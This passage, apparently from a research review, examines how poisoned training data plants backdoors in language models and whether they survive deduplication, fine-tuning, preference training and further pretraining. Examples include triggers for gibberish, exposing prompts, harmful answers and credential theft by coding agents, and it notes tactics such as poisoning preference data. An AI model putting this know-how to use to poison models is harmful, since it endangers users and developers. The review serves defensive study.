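| Varied text | 4 words | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | Practically zero |

The varied sentence also associates the bakery with being closed on Mondays, but neither method compares meaning. A short association is even harder to find in a longer document. A three-word trigger is shorter than a five-token group, so it adds nothing to s unless the surrounding words also match. Lowering the thresholds until three shared words counted as duplication wouldn't help, because ordinary documents often share short phrases and the program would delete most of the corpus.

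### What remains after deduplication

Deduplication reduces verbatim recall. Lee and colleagues found that it made models reproduce memorised text about ten times less often. Kandpal and colleagues tested two models from that work and found a reduction of about 20 times, using a different way of counting. Neither result suggests that deduplication would weaken a backdoor taught by varied documents, because deduplication would leave those documents in the corpus.

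A dataset labelled "deduplicated" can still contain many copies. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a large web dataset whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. Shilov and colleagues found more than 700,000 sequences that each occurred at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama, whose makers had removed almost half of an earlier dataset by discarding near-duplicate documents. These sequences remained because pages that differ overall can share a passage.

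Shilov and colleagues sampled sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that the dataset held another 4,000 near duplicates of each within 14 edits. Removing exact 50-token matches would still leave about 2,500 near duplicates of each sequence within 20 edits. A planted paragraph repeated on many otherwise different pages could therefore survive document-level deduplication, and slightly altered copies could also survive exact matching.

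If deduplication misses poisoned documents, it also raises their share of the corpus. For example, if it removes half the corpus but none of the varied poisoned documents, their share doubles while their number stays the same. This should matter little if the number needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant across corpus sizes, but it would help the attacker if backdoors fade when diluted by clean data, as memorised passages do.

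### Copies against distinct poisoned examples

The one direct comparison comes from image generation. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They poisoned training images by adding a visible mark and a false caption, for example labelling images of other objects as garbage trucks. When asked for a garbage truck, the model often produced an image with the mark, and many of these images didn't show a garbage truck. In one experiment, they kept the poison rate fixed and compared poisoning random images with poisoning images that had duplicates in the training set. The table gives the share of generated images that contained the mark.

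| Dataset | Poison rate | Random images poisoned | Duplicated images poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 94.0% | 99.0% |

Poisoning duplicated images had a slightly larger effect in every row. The increases ranged from 0.3 to 4.0 percentage points when Pan and colleagues counted images that matched the prompt separately from those that didn't. Each percentage comes from 1,000 generated images, so the 0.8-point difference in the second row is well within sampling error, and differences between training runs could account for some of the others.

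This is weak evidence about language models. The poison rates were thousands of times higher than in the gibberish experiments, and the target prompt was an ordinary caption instead of a rare phrase. The fine-tuning also made dozens of passes over small datasets, so it repeated even the random poisoned images many times. The experiment therefore didn't compare a single exposure with repeated ones.

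No one has measured how many copies of one poisoned example have the same effect in language models as a given number of distinct ones. Souly et al. and Hu et al. planted varied documents, while the Hubble and mosaic-memory experiments repeated text that contained no backdoor. A direct test would keep the number of exposures at 250 and vary the number of distinct documents, for instance 250 documents seen once each, 50 seen five times each and one seen 250 times, then measure how well the backdoor works on new prompts.

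Whether exact copies can plant a backdoor may depend on the target behaviour. Copies of one page of gibberish could produce a working gibberish backdoor if the model memorised the page and the trigger alone was enough to make it reproduce the text. A backdoor that switches the model to German has to produce replies that fit each new question, so a memorised German page would be less useful.

Until someone runs such a test, an auditor needs to report both the number of distinct poisoned documents and the number of exposures. If a corpus contains 40 distinct planted pages, each appearing ten times, and the developer trains on it twice, the model would see 40 distinct documents but have 800 exposures. For the gibberish backdoor, 40 is below the dose of 100 that failed, while 800 is well above the dose of 250 that worked. Removing the duplicates before training would leave 40 documents and 80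 exposures, both below the dose that failed.

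## What safety training does to a backdoor added during fine-tuning

Poisoned fine-tuning data can implant a backdoor that works almost every time, but a developer may train the model in several more stages before releasing it. Results seem to conflict on whether the backdoor survives those stages. Backdoors lasted through safety training in the best-known experiment, but in most newer ones, later training removed most or all of the effect, in one case with about a hundred examples.

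### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave models backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors with further training. According to Souly and colleagues, the models were Anthropic's Claude models and had two types of backdoor. One made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and the other made it reply with a short hostile phrase. Some triggers referred to events after the model's deployment.

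The backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models with a hidden chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes before its answer and the user doesn't see). Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

RL had less effect on the code backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the backdoor remained active after RL in which a preference model rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the triggered model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after RL than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved capability as explanations, since a model that writes better code may also write more convincing vulnerabilities.

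*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that some backdoors survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of poisoned examples needed to create one that does. They also controlled the fine-tuning, whereas an outside attacker may get only a few dozen examples into someone else's dataset.

### A hundred counter-examples

Souly and colleagues tested conditions closer to an outside attacker's. They took two GPT-3.5 models with the German switch, one fine-tuned on 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other on 180. In their earlier runs, 90 had been enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. They then fine-tuned both models on up to 1,000 German questions with English answers. In these experiments a German answer represented a harmful one, so an English answer to a German question represented a refusal.

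Training on 50 to 100 of these counter-examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 30% but did not reach zero. The batch size was one, so 100 counter-examples produced 100 updates, about as many as the 90 poisoned examples had. A normal safety dataset is far larger, with thousands of examples.

The backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely used a method such as LoRA, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights. A backdoor trained into all of the model's weights might survive more safety training.

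### Why counter-examples are a harder test

Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to describe what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, the average of −log π(y | x) when x is a triggered prompt and y is the target behaviour. A strong backdoor has a low loss. After one clean step with learning rate η,

new L_b ≈ L_b − η × (g_b · g_c).

Here g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Each has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The dot product g_b · g_c is positive when the clean step strengthens the backdoor, negative when the step weakens it, and zero when the step has no effect on it to first order.

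Zhan and colleagues measured a scaled version of this product in three coding models and found it was negative in each, so ordinary training on coding tasks should have weakened the backdoor a little at every step. If clean training had no effect on the backdoor, the product would be close to zero. The approximation holds only for small steps near the starting point, and the product can change during training, but it explains how data without the trigger could slowly erode a backdoor.

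Counter-examples probably make the product much more negative. The model already answers English questions in English, so another such example barely changes its parameters. It usually answers German questions in German, so training it to answer one in English produces a larger update. That update also directly opposes answering in German, which is what the trigger causes the model to do.

A backdoor that survives counter-examples has therefore passed a harder test than one that survives the same amount of general clean data. A paper that removes a backdoor with counter-examples shows what a developer could do after guessing the target behaviour. Harmful answers are easy to guess because nearly all safety training covers them, but few developers would think to teach a model to answer German questions in English. Corrective examples that contain the trigger, like the 200 or so that Bouger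 and colleagues used, are even more direct, but the developer must know the trigger to write them.

### A hundred thousand harmless examples

General clean data can also remove a backdoor if there is enough of it. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples and their matching refusals, then continued with harmless instructions only. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They equate this with 32,000 steps, but at their batch size of 32, 100,000 examples is about 3,100 steps.

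The harmless data contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests. A backdoor may last longer when the later data doesn't address its trigger or target behaviour, but this evidently doesn't make it permanent. A smaller amount of harmless data left more of the backdoor in place. For example, twenty poisoned examples at the start of a 10,000-example dataset still left a backdoor.

Some of the loss of the backdoor could come from general damage to the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%. They attribute part of the fall to the model no longer answering with the letter of its choice, and suspect that better harmless data would have prevented the decline. Training that damages ordinary abilities this much may also weaken a backdoor more than a careful developer's training would.

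The counter-examples for GPT-3.5 and the harmless data for Llama differed a thousandfold in number, but only about thirtyfold in training updates. Even the comparison of updates is rough, because the models, target behaviours and learning rates differed, and the larger amount of training brought the attack success rate (ASR) closer to zero.

### Preference training on harmful requests

Sanderson and colleagues tested the kind of safety training that developers use. Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned 90 of these 4,500 examples (2% of them, or 0.4% of the whole dataset) by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. After SFT, the attack success rate was above 90%, while the models gave almost no harmful answers without the trigger.

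They then trained the poisoned models on clean preference pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using either DPO or RL with a reward model. Both methods reduced ASR to nearly zero in all four models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, ASR after clean DPO was 0% even when SFT had included 180 poisoned examples. Zero successes on 250 triggered test prompts means the true rate is below about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

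Although 90 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor in this model, it would take more than 180 for the backdoor to survive this DPO stage, if any number would. The preference pairs worked much like counter-examples because they covered harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as worse. Training on them directly lowered the relative probability of the answers that the trigger elicited.

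*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a similar result for Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5. Repeating safety training once made backdoors with short triggers almost ineffective, but backdoors with another trigger design survived several rounds.

### When the preference data are poisoned too

How well safety training removes a backdoor depends on whether the preference data are clean. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in SFT, about 22 examples, and reversed the preferred answer in 1% of the DPO pairs, the attack success rate on Qwen3 1.7B was 100%. Poisoning 2% of the SFT refusals and 0.5% of the DPO pairs gave a rate of 60.8%, and poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone gave 92.8%.

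Sanderson and colleagues call the general pattern a "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attacker looks negligible when tested alone. This fits the SFT poison, which had no visible effect after clean DPO, but not the DPO poison, which produced an ASR of 92.8% by itself. Their comparisons at an equal total budget add a percentage of 4,500 refusals to a percentage of a separate preference dataset, so two budgets of 1.5% needn't contain the same number of poisoned examples.

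In RL, a reward model trained with 5% of its preference pairs reversed produced almost no backdoor by itself. After SFT with 2% of the refusals poisoned, the same reward model produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, though not in Qwen3 1.7B. One likely reason is that RL can reinforce only answers the model sometimes gives. After clean SFT, the model refuses harmful requests even with the trigger, so the corrupt reward model has no harmful answers to reward. A model trained on poisoned SFT data already gives such answers when RL starts.

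From these results, Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the poisoned preferences in the two-stage experiments were present from the start of DPO or RL and could have kept the backdoor active before the clean pairs could remove it. The experiments therefore don't show that a backdoor can return after an entirely clean stage.

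Sanderson and colleagues tested this more directly by applying poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then RL with a poisoned reward model. The RL stage did not revive the backdoor in Llama 8B or Qwen3 8B, which looks more like removal than dormancy, though a different kind of later training might still revive it.

Another experiment used different triggers in the SFT and DPO stages. A separate, clean reward model scored Llama's answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Poisoning the DPO stage therefore did little to preserve an SFT backdoor that used a different trigger.

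### Coding agents after ordinary training

Some developers take a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own product. Zhan and colleagues studied a backdoor already in the model when the developer receives it. The model is a software-engineering agent that reads code and issues commands to fix bugs. When a certain comment appears in the code, the model issues a command that would send a file of credentials to an attacker.

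Zhan and colleagues implanted the backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, using 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with a clean counterpart. The developer then trained the models in two stages, neither of which taught safety. The first was 3,000 steps of SFT with eight examples per step, nearly five passes over 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks. The second was 150 steps of RL with a reward for fixing bugs.

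Supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B model and 7% in the 30B model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Each rate comes from 100 prompts containing the trigger, with one answer per prompt, so no model's count of successful attacks changed by more than one during reinforcement learning.

The backdoor's measured success rate could be higher under a different test. Zhan and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. A prompt that produces the command in 40% of randomly sampled answers could count as a failure under greedy decoding, but would almost certainly count as a success under Pass@32, which requires only one success in 32 sampled answers.

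An earlier version of the experiment left much more of the backdoor in place. SFT reduced ASR from 100% to 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, and after RL it was 44% and 55%. In that version, the data for implanting the backdoor, testing it and training the model afterwards partly overlapped. The implanting data shared only one complete record with the test data and two with the developer's training data. Having different records of the same task across these datasets may matter more, since the trigger could work better in a task the model has already been trained on. Zhan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, and ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

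They also tested the trigger in the earliest possible position in a task. In the earlier version, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% during RL. This rise is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 prompts, but it comes from a single training run. In the main version, the 7B model's ASR on the same test was 2% both before and after RL. The 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, which is within ordinary sampling error.

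### New data and small updates

More training on the same records did little to remove the rest of the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model for another 3,100 steps on the original 5,000 records, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 20% to 17%. After up to 800 further steps, it was 16%. When they instead trained the model on 4,871 new records for 3,100 steps, ASR fell from 17% to 2%.

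Further passes over records the model has already seen probably produce only small updates, as with exact copies of a poisoned document. The comparison is confounded because the new records came from failed attempts at tasks and the run that used them was longer than its counterpart. It still suggests that the number of steps alone is an incomplete measure of the clean dose, just as the number of exposures is an incomplete measure of the poison.

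Small updates could also explain why RL left the backdoor intact. The RL learning rate peaked at a hundredth of the SFT rate, and RL ran for a twentieth as many steps. The type of optimiser that Zhan and colleagues used moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so in total RL could move it about 1/2,000 as far as SFT could. This comparison is crude, but the task results are consistent with it. On a benchmark of 300 bugs, the share that the 7B model fixed rose from 6.7% to 9.0% during RL, while the 3B model's share stayed at 6.7%.

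The reward didn't penalise the backdoor either, because it measured only how well the model fixed the bug. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found a similar pattern in another coding agent with a backdoor implanted by SFT. The poisoned SFT had made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and later RL recovered most or all of that loss while preserving the backdoor. These experiments suggest that developers can't rely on task training to remove a backdoor. They don't show whether RL that penalised dangerous commands would remove these backdoors.

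The 30B model is a less realistic case than the other two. It fixed 33.7% of the bugs before the backdoor was added and only 6.7% afterwards. A developer who knew how well the original model performed would probably have noticed the drop.

### Cleaning up the poisoned task

A user might instead retrain a model on clean examples of the task that an attacker poisoned. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this with three small models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their baseline attack used a fixed trigger of rare tokens, meant to produce a stock refusal. The models trained three times on data containing 2,000 poisoned examples, 40% of the total.

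Three passes over 5,000 clean reviews reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70% in Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 46% to 0% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 87% to 4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The backdoor survived best in the smallest model, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences, because the triggers had 3, 10 and 15 tokens respectively and the backdoor in the 1.5B model was weak to begin with.

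Cui and colleagues then trained the models on 5,000 mathematics problems and 467 programming tasks. For the two larger models, they mixed in 2,000 clean reviews, and ASR ended at 0% and 2%. Direct clean-up had left the backdoor mostly intact in the smallest model, with an ASR of 70%. Training on the unrelated tasks, without further reviews, reduced that to below 30%.

Cui and colleagues attribute the erosion to a conflict between the clean and poisoned gradients, much as Zhan and colleagues do. In the 0.5B model, however, the two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20. A positive value means they point in partly the same direction, so a training step on clean data should slightly strengthen the backdoor, yet ASR fell by 30 points. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients only at the model's last layer, and the sign may be different over all its parameters. The gradient explanation is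 broadly reasonable, but it isn't yet a reliable way to predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

Both teams also show that an attacker who prepares for later training can make a backdoor last much longer, so their baselines describe ordinary backdoors, not the worst case.

### Poison and clean doses side by side

The table gives the number of distinct poisoned examples in each experiment and the training that followed.

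| Model and target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Later training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, German switch | 90 or 180 | SFT, 100 counter-examples | Over 80% | Below 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers | Several counts | SFT, 100,000 harmless examples | Depends on count | Near 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful answers | 90 | DPO, clean safety preferences | Over 90% | 0% |
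| Four models from 1.7B to 8B, harmful answers | 90 | RL, clean reward model | Over 90% | Near 0% |
| 3B, 7B and 30B coding agents, credential theft | 2,345 | SFT, 5,000 clean records, about five passes | 100% | 8%, 20%, 7% |
| The same agents after SFT | 2,345 | RL, 150 steps on coding tasks | 8%, 20%, 7% | 7%, 20%, 8% |
| 7B coding agent after longer SFT | 2,345 | SFT, 4,871 new records | 17% | 2% |
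| 3B and 7B coding agents, earlier data split | 2,500 | SFT, 5,000 clean records, about five passes | 100% | 49%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, stock refusal | 2,000 | SFT, 5,000 clean reviews, three passes | 100%, 46%, 87% | 70%, 0%, 4% |

The number of poisoned examples is a poor predictor of how well a backdoor survives later training (last column). Backdoors taught with 2,000 or more examples still worked on 0% to 70% of triggered prompts, depending on the model and the later training. The number of clean examples in that training isn't a much better predictor, since 100 examples weakened the backdoor more in GPT-3.5 than 5,000 reviews did in Qwen2.5 0.5B.

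The behaviour that the later data correct seems to matter more. Two experiments that used safety preferences from HH-RLHF for DPO show the clearest contrast. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor produced harmful answers, and DPO removed it. Hu and colleagues' command-line assistant had a backdoor from pretraining that produced an unwanted command. In one 4B version, its Pass@32 ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. Preferences about harmful conversation are directly relevant to harmful answers but have little to do with an unwanted command. However, the two backdoors were also introduced at different stages and with very different amounts of poison, so the target behaviour may not fully explain the difference.

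The same reasoning could explain part of the disagreement with *Sleeper Agents*. A preference model that rewards harmless conversation is unlikely to penalise a vulnerability in code, especially if the trigger never appears during RL. It would penalise the hostile phrase, but the backdoored model doesn't produce that phrase without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues emphasise differences in model size and hidden reasoning. They note that they removed backdoors with SFT, mostly from smaller models, and they think the setting of *Sleeper Agents* may be more realistic. The 30B coding agent is a partial counterexample, since ordinary SFT removed most of its backdoor. However, that model had no hidden reasoning to preserve and had lost much of its ability when the backdoor was added.

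SFT was the most effective remedy in *Sleeper Agents* too, and it caused nearly all of the decline in the coding agents, so the results on SFT disagree less than they first appear to. The effect of RL varies more. It removed the backdoor for harmful answers when the reward penalised those answers, but left the coding backdoor intact when the reward concerned only bugs and the updates were tiny. A claim that a backdoor survived RL therefore means little without the reward and the learning rate.

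### Varying both numbers at once

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs to survive depends on the poison and on the safety training, so the most useful experiment would vary both. Souly and colleagues came closest to this. They tracked Llama models with different poison counts through long clean training, and gave GPT-3.5 models with two poison counts an increasing number of counter-examples. Sanderson and colleagues varied the SFT poison from 0.5% to 4% of the refusals, but didn't vary the amount of clean DPO data. Zhan and colleagues varied the clean training but used one set of poisoned examples, and Cui and colleagues also kept the number of poisoned examples fixed.

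None of these experiments found a poison count at which a backdoor began to survive a fixed course of safety training. In Llama and Qwen3 1.7B, the backdoor's success rate ended at or near zero for every count tested. This could mean that no number of poisoned examples would have been enough, or that the counts tested were too low.

A full test would train models on, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 poisoned examples, then safety-train each with different amounts of data, using several seeds for every combination. Its main purpose would be to measure how the amount of safety data needed to remove the backdoor changes with the number of poisoned examples. If that amount stays the same, a developer can remove even a heavily poisoned backdoor of that kind with a modest set of counter-examples. If it grows in proportion, an attacker can force the developer to collect more counter-examples by planting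 more poisoned ones.

The GPT-3.5 results don't show whether a model with more poisoned examples needs more counter-examples. Souly and colleagues give a single range of 50 to 100 counter-examples for the models with 90 and 180 poisoned examples. Both models could have needed about 75, or the first could have needed 50 and the second 100.

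## What safety training does to a backdoor planted in pretraining

Text that an attacker plants on the web enters a model during pretraining, so a backdoor learned from it has to survive all the developer's later training. Few teams have trained a model on poisoned web text and then turned it into a finished assistant, because each amount of poisoned text they test needs its own pretraining run. In their experiments, some backdoors survived almost intact and others disappeared.

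### Four behaviours at a poison rate of 0.1%

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data can persist through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models based on the open OLMo family, with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The planted documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The clean SFT data combined helpful conversations from OpenAssistant with the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, and DPO used the same two sources.

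They tested four behaviours, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish:** the trigger makes the model produce random characters.
- **Prompt repetition:** the trigger makes the model repeat the text it was given, which could expose a developer's confidential instructions.
- **Harmful answers:** the trigger makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.
- **Biased comparisons:** the model favours one product over its rival, or gets a factual comparison wrong. This has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

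Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after SFT and DPO. By that standard, every behaviour except giving harmful answers persisted. A behaviour could meet the standard even if post-training removed most of its effect. They had no numerical scores from before post-training for most of the behaviours.

The backdoor that produces gibberish survived safety training best. After DPO, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of test prompts, while the same models wrote normally without it. The prompt-repetition backdoor exposed slightly less text in the smallest model, and more in the larger ones, than a clean model did when given a hand-written request to reveal its prompt.

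The result for harmful answers is harder to interpret. The trigger did not consistently increase unsafe answers, measured with a safety classifier, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor. But the trigger often made the poisoned models write incoherently, so some of its effect had survived.

The models may never have learned the backdoor behaviour properly. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 5% of OLMo's usual data, and their 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A model that weak may be unable to write a coherent harmful answer even before safety training. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that safety training removes this kind of backdoor from a capable model.

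The biased comparisons also look less durable in later work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that clean SFT removed most of a similar bias, especially in the larger models. This is consistent with the earlier finding, which was only that some bias remained.

Repetition of the poison may also matter here. Each run drew its planted text from 40 question-and-answer pairs. At a poison rate of 0.1% and roughly 50 tokens per pair, each pair would have appeared more than 1,000 times in the smallest model's training and about 26,000 times in the largest's. Such heavy repetition might teach a model particular answers more than a general preference. However, the bias before SFT was about as strong in large models as in small ones, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

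### The smallest dose of gibberish that survived

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the lowest poison rate at which the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. They reduced the rate tenfold at a time, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and trained all five model sizes at each rate. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%. The backdoor clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%.

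Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was 1 million poisoned tokens and 0.0001% was 100,000. The 250 documents that implanted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts. Based on token count, that backdoor might or might not have survived the same post-training.

It looks weaker when we count documents. Zhang and colleagues report rates, not document counts, but their gibberish answers were only 256 bytes long. If a planted conversation came to between 100 and 300 tokens, the backdoor survived at a dose of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 documents, and the next lower dose, which left no clear backdoor, was roughly 300 to 1,000 documents, still more than 250. Neither comparison is decisive, because the documents differed in more than length, but together they are a good reason not to assume that 250 documents would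 be enough for a gibberish backdoor to survive.

A backdoor's failure at the lowest poisoning rate doesn't show that post-training removed it. Zhang and colleagues plotted only post-training results for the different rates, so the models with 100,000 poisoned tokens may never have acquired the backdoor.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is also an easy case for an attacker. The preference pairs used for DPO contain two readable answers, one more helpful or less harmful than the other. Training a model to prefer the better answer does little to discourage it from producing random characters after a trigger. Training it on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers would be a much harsher test.

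### Slow fading under more clean pretraining

A backdoor can fade before post-training begins. Souly and colleagues studied this with the German switch in Pythia 6.9B. They took a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining and trained it on batches containing poisoned examples until the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. ASR declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches.

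They tested only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. The runs also covered only a small part of normal pretraining, lasting 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size) when the original pretraining had another 72,000 steps to go.

In a separate run, Souly and colleagues poisoned a checkpoint near the end of pretraining with five batches, or 5,120 examples, then trained it on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, ASR falls by as many percentage points between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

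For example, suppose a backdoor loses 10 points each time the number of clean steps grows tenfold. It would lose 30 points over the first 1,000 steps but fewer than 20 over the next 71,000. If the pattern held, a backdoor that survived the first few thousand steps could last for most of pretraining.

Such an extrapolation may not hold, because the curve comes from fewer than 1,000 steps and a logarithmic fit over a short range can fail over a longer one. Souly and colleagues also used the learning rate from the end of Pythia's schedule, its lowest point. Poison from earlier in training would face larger updates, which might erode it faster.

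Poison from the web, however, wouldn't normally arrive in one burst. If 250 documents are scattered at random through 260 billion tokens, the last one comes about 1 billion tokens before the end on average. Each new document also reinforces what the model learned from the earlier ones. So the backdoor would have to survive much less uninterrupted clean pretraining than in the longer Pythia runs.

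Many developers now add a midtraining stage on carefully selected text, which would lengthen the period of training on clean data. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether such a stage affects how poison persists. Their experiments went directly from pretraining to SFT.

### Simulated alignment on Pythia

Souly and colleagues then tested the German switch against a stand-in for safety training. They trained the poisoned Pythia models for 250 steps on 2,000 counter-examples consisting of German questions with English answers. In some versions, they first taught the models to follow instructions, using up to 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset.

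The attack success rate fell almost to zero with or without the instruction training. The models had probably seen thousands of poisoned examples during pretraining, but a fairly small set of counter-examples was still enough to suppress the backdoor.

Like the counter-examples for GPT-3.5, these were a harder test than general safety data. The result applies more to behaviours that ordinary safety data already target, such as answering harmful requests, than to the German switch.

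Souly and colleagues write that their pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training", but they did not post-train the gibberish models or use DPO on models with either pretraining backdoor.

Hu and colleagues cite both the 250-document study and the work of Zhang and colleagues as showing that pretraining poison can induce behaviours that survive SFT and DPO. Only the work of Zhang and colleagues supports that statement. The two papers are easy to confuse because they share two authors and both plant a gibberish backdoor, but citing them together attaches the 250-document figure to a result from a different experiment.

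### A command-line assistant

The strongest evidence that a pretraining backdoor can survive safety training comes from Hu and colleagues' experiments. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the architecture of the open Qwen3 family. They then used clean SFT, DPO and RL to turn each model into an assistant that answers requests with shell commands. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant run an unauthorised command.

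The experiments used two triggers in separate models. One was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, and the tests used paths that did not appear in any of the planted documents. The other was a rare string of symbols in a block of text attached to an ordinary task.

The table shows results for a poison rate of 0.1% and planted documents that stated the rule in prose. Each cell gives Pass@32 ASR, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 answers contained the command, followed by Pass@1, the share of all answers that contained it. Figures are averages over three seeds.

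| Trigger and model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% / 0.3% | 14.2% / 0.7% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 13.1% / 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% / 0.1% | 55.9% / 14.1% | 56.0% / 13.6% | 51.9% / 10.9% |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% / 3.8% | 92.0% / 48.7% | 91.3% / 48.3% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 0.3% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
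| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% / 0.0% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 0.8% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% / 0.0% | 13.1% / 2.2% | 13.8% / 2.3% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

When the trigger was the file path, the finished 4B assistant produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts and in about half of its individual answers. When the trigger was the rare string, it produced the command at least once on 10.5% of prompts and in about one in 56 answers. A user who made a single request would therefore be much more likely to get the command with the file path than with the rare string.

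Pass@32 can also understate how much a backdoor fades, because a prompt counts as a full success whether it produces the command in ten of 32 answers or only five. Between SFT and the end of RL, the 1.7B model's Pass@32 with the file path fell from 55.9% to 51.9%, a relative drop of 7%, while its Pass@1 fell from 14.1% to 10.9%, or 23%. In the 4B model, neither measure fell.

Results also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. After RL, the file path backdoor worked reliably at 4B, with results ranging from 87.9% to 96.7%. With the rare string, they ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

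### Why the backdoor appeared only after SFT

In five of the six rows, the backdoor was weak or almost absent after pretraining, and in the sixth, a single run accounts for most of the average. SFT then increased the score in every row, although its data contained no poison. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test's conversation format, which the models learned only during SFT.

The base models also scored close to zero on harmless shell tasks in the same conversation format, which supports this explanation. If a model can't yet give the right command when asked, its failure to give the planted one is weak evidence of what it has learned.

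Unlike the others, one 4B model already had a Pass@32 of 85.0% with the file path before SFT, which raised that row's average to 30.2%. At least some of the association was therefore usable straight after pretraining, and small differences between runs may affect whether it shows.

SFT may also have brought out the backdoor in another way. About half of the general training mixture taught the models to write shell commands, which made them more likely to answer any request with a command. That would bring out a backdoor whose target behaviour is a command, even if the models already knew the conversation format. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of learning the format, but in either case a base model that shows little sign of a backdoor can become an assistant with a strong one after clean training.

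The SFT data also included safety examples, so this stage could have revealed the backdoor and weakened it at the same time.

### How hard the later training pushed

The SFT stage included about 64,000 clean examples of terminal use and 15,000 safety examples, and the model saw each five times. The file-path backdoor in the 4B model still appeared in nearly half of all answers afterward. In the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues backdoored by fine-tuning, far less clean data, about five passes over 5,000 records, had cut ASR from 100% to 20% or less.

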